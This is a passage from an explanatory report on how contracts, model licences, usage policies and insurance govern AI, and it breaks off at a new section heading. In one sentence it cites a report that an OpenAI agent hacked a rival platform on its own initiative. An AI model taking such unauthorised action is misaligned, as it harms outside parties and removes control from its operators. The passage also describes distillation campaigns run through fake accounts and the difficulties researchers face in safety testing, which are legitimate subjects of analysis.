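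Copyright infringement depends partly on how the customer uses the model, and vendors dealt with that by attaching conditions. They could do the same if they object that safety depends on the customer's use. A developer could offer to cover injuries caused by discharge letters, up to a fixed amount, if the integrator kept the filters on, tested each new version and had a doctor read every letter. The developer would then have a financial reason to find faults in its model, and the integrator would have one to follow the conditions.

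These contracts may lack safety requirements because too few customers demand them. A business that publishes an infringing image expects to be sued itself, while an unsafe product often harms people who have no say in the contract. A hospital does have a reason to ask for safety terms, because a patient could sue it, but one hospital can't threaten a developer's sales the way the whole business market could in 2023.

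### Free forms that either side can use

Companies that don't want to start from the other side's draft can use a free standard form. Common Paper and Bonterms publish such forms for software deals, including terms for AI. A form that neither party wrote can shorten the negotiation, and a safety promise in a popular form could reach vendors too small to draft their own. But a vendor that dislikes the promise can delete it or insist on its own terms, so download counts are weak evidence of what companies sign.

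Vendors' own terms can instead leave checking to the customer. IPsoft states that it does not test or verify its AI features' outputs and that customers should review them independently. A hospital that wanted a testing warranty from such a vendor would have to reverse the standard text.

### How banks get stronger terms

A bank is in a stronger position than the hospital because its regulator requires certain contract terms, which the bank can't waive to close a deal. These requirements affect many AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, 75% of responding financial firms already used AI, and outside companies were involved in implementing about a third of the uses.

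In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, and set out when the firm can end the contract. For services that support critical or important functions, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect its performance, let the firm and its regulator inspect it, and support a transition period if the firm leaves.

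A cloud company could lose most of its financial customers if it refused such terms, but it would not want to negotiate them afresh with every bank. It therefore made sense to write a standard addendum, and Reed and colleagues found that suppliers did so under Britain's outsourcing rules. The regulator thus gave a small bank some of the bargaining power of the whole industry.

Suppliers outside the EU can face the same pressure. If a European lender buys credit scores from a fintech company in Nairobi, the lender may demand audit rights and incident notices even if it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the Kenyan company.

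These terms mainly cover a service's availability, data security and openness to inspection. A bank could use its audit right to ask how a supplier tests its model, but DORA doesn't list any tests of the model's behaviour. A developer's terms for finance can also reduce its responsibility. For example, OpenAI's service terms describe ChatGPT for Financial Services as for information only and leave the customer responsible for any decision made with it. A bank would have to separately negotiate the duties it needs.

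### The problem of promising what an agent will do

AI agents may be harder to cover with such terms. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses how to reach it, sometimes by using other software or other agents. Because this makes agents unpredictable, Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making promises about performance. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

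Existing terms are consistent with their prediction. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for supervising them in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Vendors are more willing to cover agents' copyright risks. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) indemnified several agent products against intellectual property claims.

Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research by Reed and colleagues. The company would benefit if people accepted that suppliers can't reasonably promise much, but the paper also recommends bringing suppliers under the regulatory systems that cover their customers, which would give companies like Microsoft more duties.

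A supplier that can't predict what an agent will do has a good reason not to guarantee that it will never do anything harmful. The supplier has a weaker reason to refuse the duties that financial regulators already require, because it can report a serious fault, keep logs and let an auditor inspect them without predicting the agent's actions. It could also accept a limited share of the losses, as it does under a liability cap.

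A promise about performance would need a standard. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators ask whether an AI system did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. A contract could use the same test, so that a supplier would be in breach if its agent made a payment no competent bank clerk would have made. Experts could disagree about what a clerk would have done, but courts already hear such arguments about human professionals.

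Regulators could strengthen the buyer's position without regulating developers directly. Reed and colleagues propose guidance on what information firms should get from their AI suppliers. Suppliers wouldn't have to provide it, but they would find it harder to refuse if every bank asked for the same information.

Britain also has a stronger option. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company must assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them, although a foreign developer's government might object.

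## Use restrictions in AI model licences

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer has to write the forbidden uses into a licence and require anyone who redistributes the model to include that licence. Tens of thousands of models carry such restrictions, but the legal basis for enforcing them is weak, and few applications built on those models repeat the restrictions.

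### What a RAIL and the Llama licence require

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor and colleagues proposed licences that would make responsible use of AI legally enforceable. Each developer would choose the restrictions for its own system. These licences became known as *Responsible AI Licenses*, or RAILs. In 2022, BigScience, an open research collaboration, published an influential RAIL adapted from the licence for its language model BLOOM.

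The BigScience licence forbids 13 uses, including breaking the law, harming children, harassing people, impersonating someone without consent and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. One ban covers using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", with no exception for text that a doctor has checked. The tool in the hospital example drafts discharge letters, which often explain test results, so an integrator that built it on this model could be in breach of the licence.

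Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include the same bans in their own licence "as an enforceable provision" and give recipients a copy of the original licence. The distributor can change most other terms. Distribution includes offering the model as an online service, and modified versions include a new model trained on the old one's outputs. This is a flow-down duty like the Pentagon's, but the parties at each step usually don't know each other.

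Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) refers to a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for the forbidden uses. These include uses related to warfare, espionage, weapons development, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery.

| | BigScience RAIL | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pass on the bans | Put them in any licence for the model and tell users about them | Give recipients a copy of the licence |
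| Acceptance | By using the model | By clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part |
| Termination | No general right; the copyright grant is "irrevocable" | Meta may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |
| Remote control | Licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely | None |

BigScience's right to restrict the model remotely has little practical value, because BigScience can't reach a file on someone else's computer. The irrevocable grant could also conflict with laws that require termination. California's AI Transparency Act requires some AI providers to make their licensees keep a feature that marks output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). If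 the licence was irrevocable, the provider might be unable to revoke it.

### The model-train case

Someone who breaks a licence may have breached a contract, infringed a copyright, or both. Copyright is more useful to a developer because the owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never agreed to the licence. A copyright claim therefore avoids the privity rule that limits most of the clauses described so far.

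The leading US case on free software licences is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that gave away software for programming model trains. He accused Matthew Katzer, who sold a competing product, of copying some of the project's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a record of the changes, all of which the licence required. Katzer argued that the licence had given him permission to copy, so at worst he had broken a contract. The trial court agreed and refused to order him to stop.

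The appeals court set that decision aside because the licence's terms were *conditions*. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who ignores it is copying without permission. A *covenant* is a separate promise, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. Jacobsen's licence allowed copying "provided that" users followed its rules, which is the usual language of a condition. The court added that such terms might be meaningless if courts couldn't order people to obey them, because money damages for this kind of breach would be speculative. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether Katzer had infringed.

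The distinction between a condition and a covenant affects how a drafter should write a use restriction. BigScience used "provided that" for the duty to pass on the bans, but put the bans themselves in a separate paragraph as things the user "cannot" do. A court could read the bans as either conditions or covenants. BigCode, a later project that released code-writing models, made obeying the bans an express condition of its licence.

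### Why copyright may not protect a model

Careful wording won't help if the developer has no copyright to license. Jacobsen's volunteers wrote their software themselves, whereas a model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers that an automated training process sets. Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because it requires a human author and excludes purely functional things.

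Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. A compiler translates code a person wrote, they argue, whereas nobody writes the weights. They compare the developer's choice of training data and methods to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. They also doubt that the training data would support a copyright claim, since developers mostly gather it automatically and own little of it. Copyright probably protects the code that runs the model, but users can replace that code. When they wrote in December 2024, no court had tested these predictions in a suit over a model licence.

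Even if copyright protected the weights, a copyright claim might not enforce bans that have little to do with copying, such as a ban on harassing people. In a case about software for a computer game, another federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term has some connection to the owner's rights under copyright law.

### What contract law adds

A developer doesn't need a copyright to sue for breach of contract, and US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. Meta's "I Accept" button easily meets that standard. But people often upload copies of a model elsewhere with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one may never have agreed to the original terms.

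Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim under state law if the claim would in effect create a copyright where Congress provided none. For years many courts followed a 1996 decision that made this very unlikely. Henderson and Lemley report that several appeals courts have since become more willing to reject such claims. They expect a few narrow bans on harmful uses to have the best chance in court and bans on building competing products to have the worst.

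A developer that sues over a breach of a use restriction and wins might still recover little in damages, because the harm from a breach, such as breaking a ban on surveillance, falls mostly on outsiders. They usually have no contract to sue under.

The BigScience licence doesn't clearly establish who can enforce its use restrictions against downstream users. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023), a software-licensing lawyer, considers what would happen if a company improved a BigScience model and one of its users harassed someone with it. The company had to make the licence's ban on harassment enforceable, but it may have no duty to enforce it. Mitchell couldn't tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue the user, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

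Mitchell describes a stronger licence that would require companies to enforce the bans against their users and report suspected violations to the original developer, and would let victims sue. A company might well avoid a model with those terms if a similar one came without them. DeepSeek and Alibaba released R1 and Qwen3, two of the most prominent open-weight models of 2025, under standard software licences that don't restrict uses.

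### How the restrictions spread

Use restrictions spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted the licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) covered 1% of the licensed model repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 of 174,163) in January 2024. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence.

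Many of the later repositories held modified versions of well-known models such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had a RAIL, so this growth doesn't mean that 41,700 developers each considered the terms. McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs ranked second among licences by number of repositories but fourth by downloads. They also interviewed four developers who had chosen RAILs, and one called licensing "not our expertise".

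One study compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses, but fewer banned military or medical uses. Licences with similar names can differ in important ways. The licence written for Stable Diffusion dropped two of the 13 bans in BigScience's licence, including the one on impersonation, even though image generators are well suited to faking pictures of real people.

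### How often the restrictions survive

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Queen's University in Canada, provides the best evidence on what happens downstream. The researchers searched for 9,112 popular Hugging Face models in Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model and didn't only mention it in a comment. Then they compared the model's licence with the licences in the GitHub project.

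In one study, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Most of these cases involved a model with an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL or the Llama licence, in a project with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence had such a licence themselves.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. They treated AI-specific licences as requiring each application to include the original terms. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules for software licences to the same links, only 3.2% were in conflict, and an earlier research team's rules gave 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues correctly argue that those rules don't cover the use restrictions found in AI licences, but the gap is too large to treat 35.5% as a settled rate of violation.

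A permissive label on an application may also be accurate, because many GitHub projects contain only the programmer's own code, which downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The programmer can license that code however they like, and the model keeps its original licence. Still, the figures suggest that someone who reads only the application's licence will seldom learn that the model's developer has banned some uses. They don't measure how often people used a model for a banned purpose.

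*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team's follow-up, traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, AI-specific labels survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The earlier study found 0.4%, but the samples and methods differed, so the higher figure may not reflect an improvement. The sample also leaves out most models on Hugging Face, because training data is declared for only 7.1% of them.

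BigCode made compliance with the use restrictions an express condition of the licence for StarCoder, its code-writing model. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications built on StarCoder that declared a known licence, but 314 of them didn't carry over the AI-specific label. The better legal wording made little visible difference to the programmers who used the model.

Software firms have tools that scan a product's components and warn about licence conflicts, but no equivalent follows an AI model from dataset to application. *Copyleft* licences, which require anyone who shares a modified program to keep it under the same terms, survived 39% of the steps from model to application, perhaps partly because they have had decades of tools and enforcement behind them. Better scanners could help, and choosing a different licence would fix an estimated 86.4% of the conflicts found in applications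 in the 2025 study. However, a scanner can only preserve the licence notice, which someone who intends to misuse the model can ignore.

Licences also change when people modify one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to drift from commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones. This happened even with Google's Gemma licence, which requires anyone who passes on a model to include a copy of the licence. The researchers infer that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

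### Lawsuits that developers did not bring

Developers had given users little reason to fear a lawsuit. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its restrictions on harmful use, despite what they considered perfect test cases. People had used Stable Diffusion and similar models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licences generally forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this, but relied on a California business law rather than the licences.

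In March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It was trying to stop them from sharing the model, and the notices didn't concern any particular harmful use. Meta gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. A year later, when a US agency asked about the risks of open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to its usage policy's ban on certain high-risk uses.

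### What hosted providers can do instead

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce its usage policy without going to court. It can scan requests for signs of misuse and restrict or close accounts. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes enforcement of usage policies across digital services as uneven. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that models didn't refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice, even though their developers' policies restricted such uses. To catch every breach, developers would also have to read a great deal of their customers' confidential material.

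Resellers can also pass use restrictions on to their customers. Databricks, a cloud company that offers several developers' models, gives its customers links to the Llama licences and Anthropic's usage policy and makes the customers responsible for complying. A developer whose model reaches customers this way may have to rely on the reseller to notice misuse.

### Distillation as a test of enforcement

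Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as *distillation*, is common and isn't itself illegal. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all had terms that forbid customers from using outputs to build competing AI. These companies have a strong commercial reason to enforce such terms, so distillation shows roughly how well they can do so when they try. Meta, by contrast, has loosened the terms for its open models. It banned using Llama 2 to improve other companies' language models, but since Llama 3.1 it has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

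Anthropic has published the most specific figures. The table draws on Rowe's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (2026), Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and a secondhand summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

| Date of accusation | Companies accused | Fake accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
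|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Seven China-based labs | No figure given | 151 million in one Alibaba operation |

The February figures come to about 670 exchanges per account and the June figures to about 1,160. A busy but honest customer could send as many, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across thousands of accounts. The increase could mean that distillation grew or that Anthropic got better at finding it. In either case, the accounts had made millions of exchanges by the time Anthropic reported them. Someone who wants a model's help with a single crime needs far fewer exchanges, so they could be harder to spot.

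These are one company's accusations against its competitors. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Tian sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's progress and calls distillation a widely used technique.

Some of the alleged conduct would be illegal regardless of Anthropic's terms. ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and access keys, but it also describes labs buying transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. A lab that only bought transcripts may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, and Henderson and Lemley point out that such terms don't bind people who get a model's output from someone else. They also consider bans on training competitors especially vulnerable in court, because competition and copyright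 law both discourage them.

Anthropic took its complaint about Alibaba to US senators. A government can impose penalties that a private contract can't, such as sanctions, but it is more likely to step in when a breach affects competition between countries than when someone uses a model to harass a neighbour.

According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models years before the US threatened sanctions, and accepted slower progress as a result. It isn't clear how much the rivals' terms influenced his decision.

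### When usage policies deter safety testing

Independent testers have to ask a model for help with a crime to find out whether it will comply. Their requests may look the same as criminals' requests, so a provider that strictly enforces its usage policy may close the testers' accounts too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued if they did such tests or published the results.

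Researchers had some grounds for concern about use restrictions. The image-generation company Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find" them and collect. Researchers were then investigating whether image models reproduced copyrighted work, and Midjourney removed the warning after they objected. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

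Longpre and colleagues proposed that major developers commit to a legal *safe harbor*, protecting good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, protecting researchers' accounts from suspension. Some companies already gave selected researchers special access, but the group considered this inadequate because the programmes lacked funding, represented too few communities and weren't independent of the companies.

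A developer could add these commitments to its usage policy, much as AI vendors added copyright indemnities to their standard terms. It would still have to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. Registering testers in advance would help it distinguish researchers from criminals, but if the developer approved each application, it could turn away its critics. An outside body such as a university could vet applicants instead.

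Researchers who test open-weight models on their own computers don't have this problem, because the developer has no account to suspend. But they can't test a company's strongest model this way unless the company releases its weights.

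## Insurance exclusions and conditions for AI

Few of the contracts described so far require anyone to pay when an AI system harms a third party. Liability insurance can cover such harm up to a limit, which gives insurers a financial reason to care how their customers use AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording that excludes generative AI from ordinary business policies, and many have filed to use it. A few others sell policies that cover AI and offer better terms to firms that pass safety tests. It is too early to tell whether either approach changes what firms do, but cyber insurance offers a comparison with a record of more than two decades.

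### Conditions, prices and exclusions

An insurer can require a firm to take a safety measure before selling it a policy, and can refuse to pay claims if the firm lied about taking it. It can also charge lower premiums to firms that take the measure. Both methods work only if the insurer knows which measures prevent losses and can check that firms have taken them.

An AI exclusion doesn't require a business to take precautions. The business may use any model, tested or not, but it must pay any resulting claims itself, which gives it a reason for care that a fully insured business lacks. This reason is weaker for a business that couldn't pay the claims anyway. If a company with $300,000 in assets faces a $2 million claim, it can lose only $300,000, and the injured person goes without the rest.

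All three methods depend on liability. If nobody can sue a firm over some kind of harm, its liability insurer never pays for that harm and has no reason to charge for it or try to prevent it.

### How a standard form reaches a policy

Much of US business insurance uses wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is owned by the data company Verisk. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes ISO's forms as the base for most insurers' commercial general liability policies. These policies pay when a customer or passer-by sues a business over an injury, damaged property or certain other wrongs, such as libel.

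Panels of insurers comment on ISO's drafts, according to Verisk's *2025 Year in Review*, and ISO files finished forms with state regulators. An insurer that wants an optional form typically files to use it in each state. Its underwriters then choose which customers' policies to attach it to, and customers lose cover only at that step.

Shared insurance wording has the same network effects as a standard bond clause, and ISO provides the coordination that bond lawyers lacked for years. ISO published its AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

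### ISO's generative-AI exclusions

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the three forms for general liability, which insurers could use from January 2026.

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate policies for products and completed work |

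Personal and advertising injury includes libel, invasion of privacy and some copyright infringement in advertisements. A firm that uses a chatbot only to write marketing copy would probably lose most from the second part of CG 40 47, the only part that CG 40 48 repeats. The first part matters more to a manufacturer or builder.

Each form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only some causal link, though they also tend to resolve doubts about exclusions in the customer's favour. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

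The definition covers any "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". Verisk based it on definitions from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The word "responses" could be read broadly. Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes thousands of defective parts on a production line. Few engineers would call that system generative, but an insurer might argue that it meets the definition because a "pass" is a response.

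The forms make no exception for a system that has passed safety tests or for output that a person has checked. If the integrator in the hospital example had CG 40 47 on its policy, having a doctor read every discharge letter would reduce the chance of an injury, but it wouldn't restore the integrator's cover if one happened.

PropertyCasualty360 presents the forms as clarifying that general liability policies were never written with this risk in mind. It also acknowledges that adding one to a policy will generally reduce cover, because the older wording didn't exclude AI. Insurers call such unplanned cover *silent AI*.

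### How far the exclusions have spread

The best count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that the company had found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. The records covered 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of about 82 each. A single insurer can account for many of these records by filing for several types of policy in every state.

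These are filings, so they show what insurers may do. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the same count, which doesn't support its headline. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

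By April, the large insurers W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to a report in The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market, since an underwriter who can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. Competition could slow the use of exclusions, because a business that relies on AI may prefer an insurer that still covers it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). No leading court case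 had tested the wording by July 2026.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the managers of benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces it in full. The exclusion removes coverage for claims connected to the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so it could apply to a company that failed to spot a stranger's deepfake. Its definition of AI covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes far more than chatbots.

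Berkley excludes claims over "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence", and any demand that the company investigate or respond to AI's risks. Directors who are sued over poor AI oversight would therefore have to pay from their own or the company's money. That might make them more careful, or reluctant to put known problems in writing. Berkley gives them no credit for good oversight, though a company with better training may face fewer claims.

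### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers cover AI explicitly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has covered declines in AI models' performance. Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, emphasises false output and wider AI liability, and Coalition helps with deepfake attacks. The comparison relies largely on public marketing material, so it doesn't show what any insurer would pay, and the paper treats its count of covered threats as an upper limit.

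The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, has made the most direct attempt to tie insurance cover to safety. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability, according to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, between annual audits. These are adversarial tests of whether the working system invents facts, leaks data, uses its tools unsafely, produces harmful output or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input.

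AIUC offers liability cover to AI vendors and to the customers that use their agents, and the price and availability depend on the audit results (Insurance Journal, 2025). The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by the AIUC-1 standard. The policy covers what ElevenLabs' agents do when customers deploy them, and certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC tests agents before it provides cover, whereas Microsoft attached testing conditions to its copyright indemnity but asks for the evidence only after a claim.

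The audit firm Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it doesn't advise the companies it audits. But according to Schellman's press release, AIUC helps applicants fix their gaps, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard and arranges the insurance. Zeltser has compared this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

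AIUC's founders reply that they have "skin in the game" because claims reduce the company's commissions (Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*). This distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but the insurer behind the policy pays the claim itself and so loses more than AIUC does. That insurer has the strongest reason to check whether the tests are any good. Outsiders could judge the tests better if AIUC published claims against certified and uncertified agents, once there are enough of both to compare.

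### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurers made similar promises to reward good security. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied application forms and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. The forms had many questions about the data a company held but few about its technical systems. Premiums depended mainly on the company's size, measured by assets or revenue, rather than on its security controls. Some insurers based their prices partly on what competitors charged.

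In 2017, Daniel Woods and colleagues compared 24 British and American insurance application forms with two widely used lists of security controls. They found a gap between what the insurers asked about and what the lists recommended, so a company could improve its security in ways its insurer never asked about and get no discount.

Better data came in 2023, when Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, matched customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had *hardened* their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, helped only when companies used it for all important access, and then reduced the likelihood by a factor of about 1.4. These are correlations, and companies that harden their systems may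 be better run in other ways. Still, the results suggest that insurers learn rather little from a yes-or-no question about multi-factor authentication.

There is less evidence that buying insurance made companies safer. Comparing insured and uninsured companies doesn't show whether it did, because cautious companies and companies that expect an attack may both be more likely to buy cover. A 2021 report from RUSI, a British security think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers and businesses had hoped. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites research finding that insurers have struggled to identify which controls reduce risk most, even as their questionnaires grew more detailed.

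Cyber insurers became much stricter after ransomware losses rose. The rating agency Fitch calculated that claims and related legal costs on standalone US cyber policies reached 73% of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. By the last quarter of 2021, US cyber insurance prices were rising by 130% a year, according to Marsh's index. Many insurers reduced the amounts they would cover and refused applicants that lacked multi-factor authentication or secure backups.

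This is the best reason to think insurers can change security practice, since a company that wanted cover often had to install the control. It is hard to say how much of the change insurers caused, because the same attacks gave companies their own reason to act. Insurers also acted only after several years of losses. From 2023, prices fell as competition returned, which made it harder for any one insurer to insist on strict terms.

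### A false answer about login security

Insurers rely on applicants' own statements, so they may discover a false answer only after a claim. In July 2022, Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had said on its application that it used multi-factor authentication for remote and administrator access. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company used it only for its firewall, and that the attackers got in through an unprotected server.

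Travelers asked the court to *rescind* the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The policyholder agreed within weeks, so it had no insurance for the attack and no court ruled on the allegations.

Rescission penalizes a company for a false answer only if the company has a loss. The insurer had taken the answer on trust, much as the Pentagon did with contractors' security scores, and nobody inside the company could earn a whistleblower's reward for correcting it. Rescission could also leave customers hurt by the attack worse off, because the policy might otherwise have paid their claims.

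### Merck and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug maker Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck claimed on its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action".

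A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges read the exclusion as applying to military action, not to an attack on accounting software that reached a drug company far from any fighting. The trial judge noted that insurers had known about state-backed cyberattacks for years but hadn't changed their wording. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

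Lloyd's, the London insurance market, responded to this kind of uncertainty by ordering clearer wording. In July 2019 it required policies to state whether they covered cyber losses (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In November 2021, its trade association published model war exclusions for cyber policies. Lloyd's then required its insurers to exclude war and state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function from their standalone cyber policies, starting on 31 March 2023. The policies also had to set out how the parties would decide which state was responsible.

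Insurers took about five years to go from the attack to that rule, but they filed the AI exclusions much sooner and with much less experience of losses. In both cases, they changed who pays for a loss, which isn't evidence that losses became less likely. Companies could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO took cyber risks out of general liability, but Rosanes reports that state-approved insurers offered no equivalent product for AI in August 2026.

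### Why a worthwhile control may not be worth buying

Suppose a safety control costs a firm $200,000 a year. It reduces the firm's premium by $50,000, which equals the expected fall in insured claims, and its uninsured losses by $100,000. It also prevents an average of $500,000 a year in harm to strangers, for which nobody is liable.

The control costs $200,000 a year and prevents $650,000 of losses, but the firm saves only $150,000, so the firm loses $50,000 a year by buying it. The table compares this with two other arrangements.

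| | Current policy | AI excluded from the policy | Firm liable for all the harm, and insured for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium saved | $50,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
| Uninsured losses avoided | $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the control | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's yearly gain or loss | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | +$450,000 |

The exclusion moves $50,000 of losses from the insurer to the firm but doesn't change the total the firm saves by adding the control. If the insurer had ignored the control when setting the premium, the exclusion would raise the firm's savings from $100,000 to $150,000, which still wouldn't cover the cost of the control.

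Liability makes the larger difference. The firm would break even on the control if the law made it pay for a tenth of the harm to strangers. An insurer could refuse to cover the firm unless it adopted the control, but the firm would be $50,000 better off with a rival insurer that didn't require it.

### The argument that insurers will regulate AI

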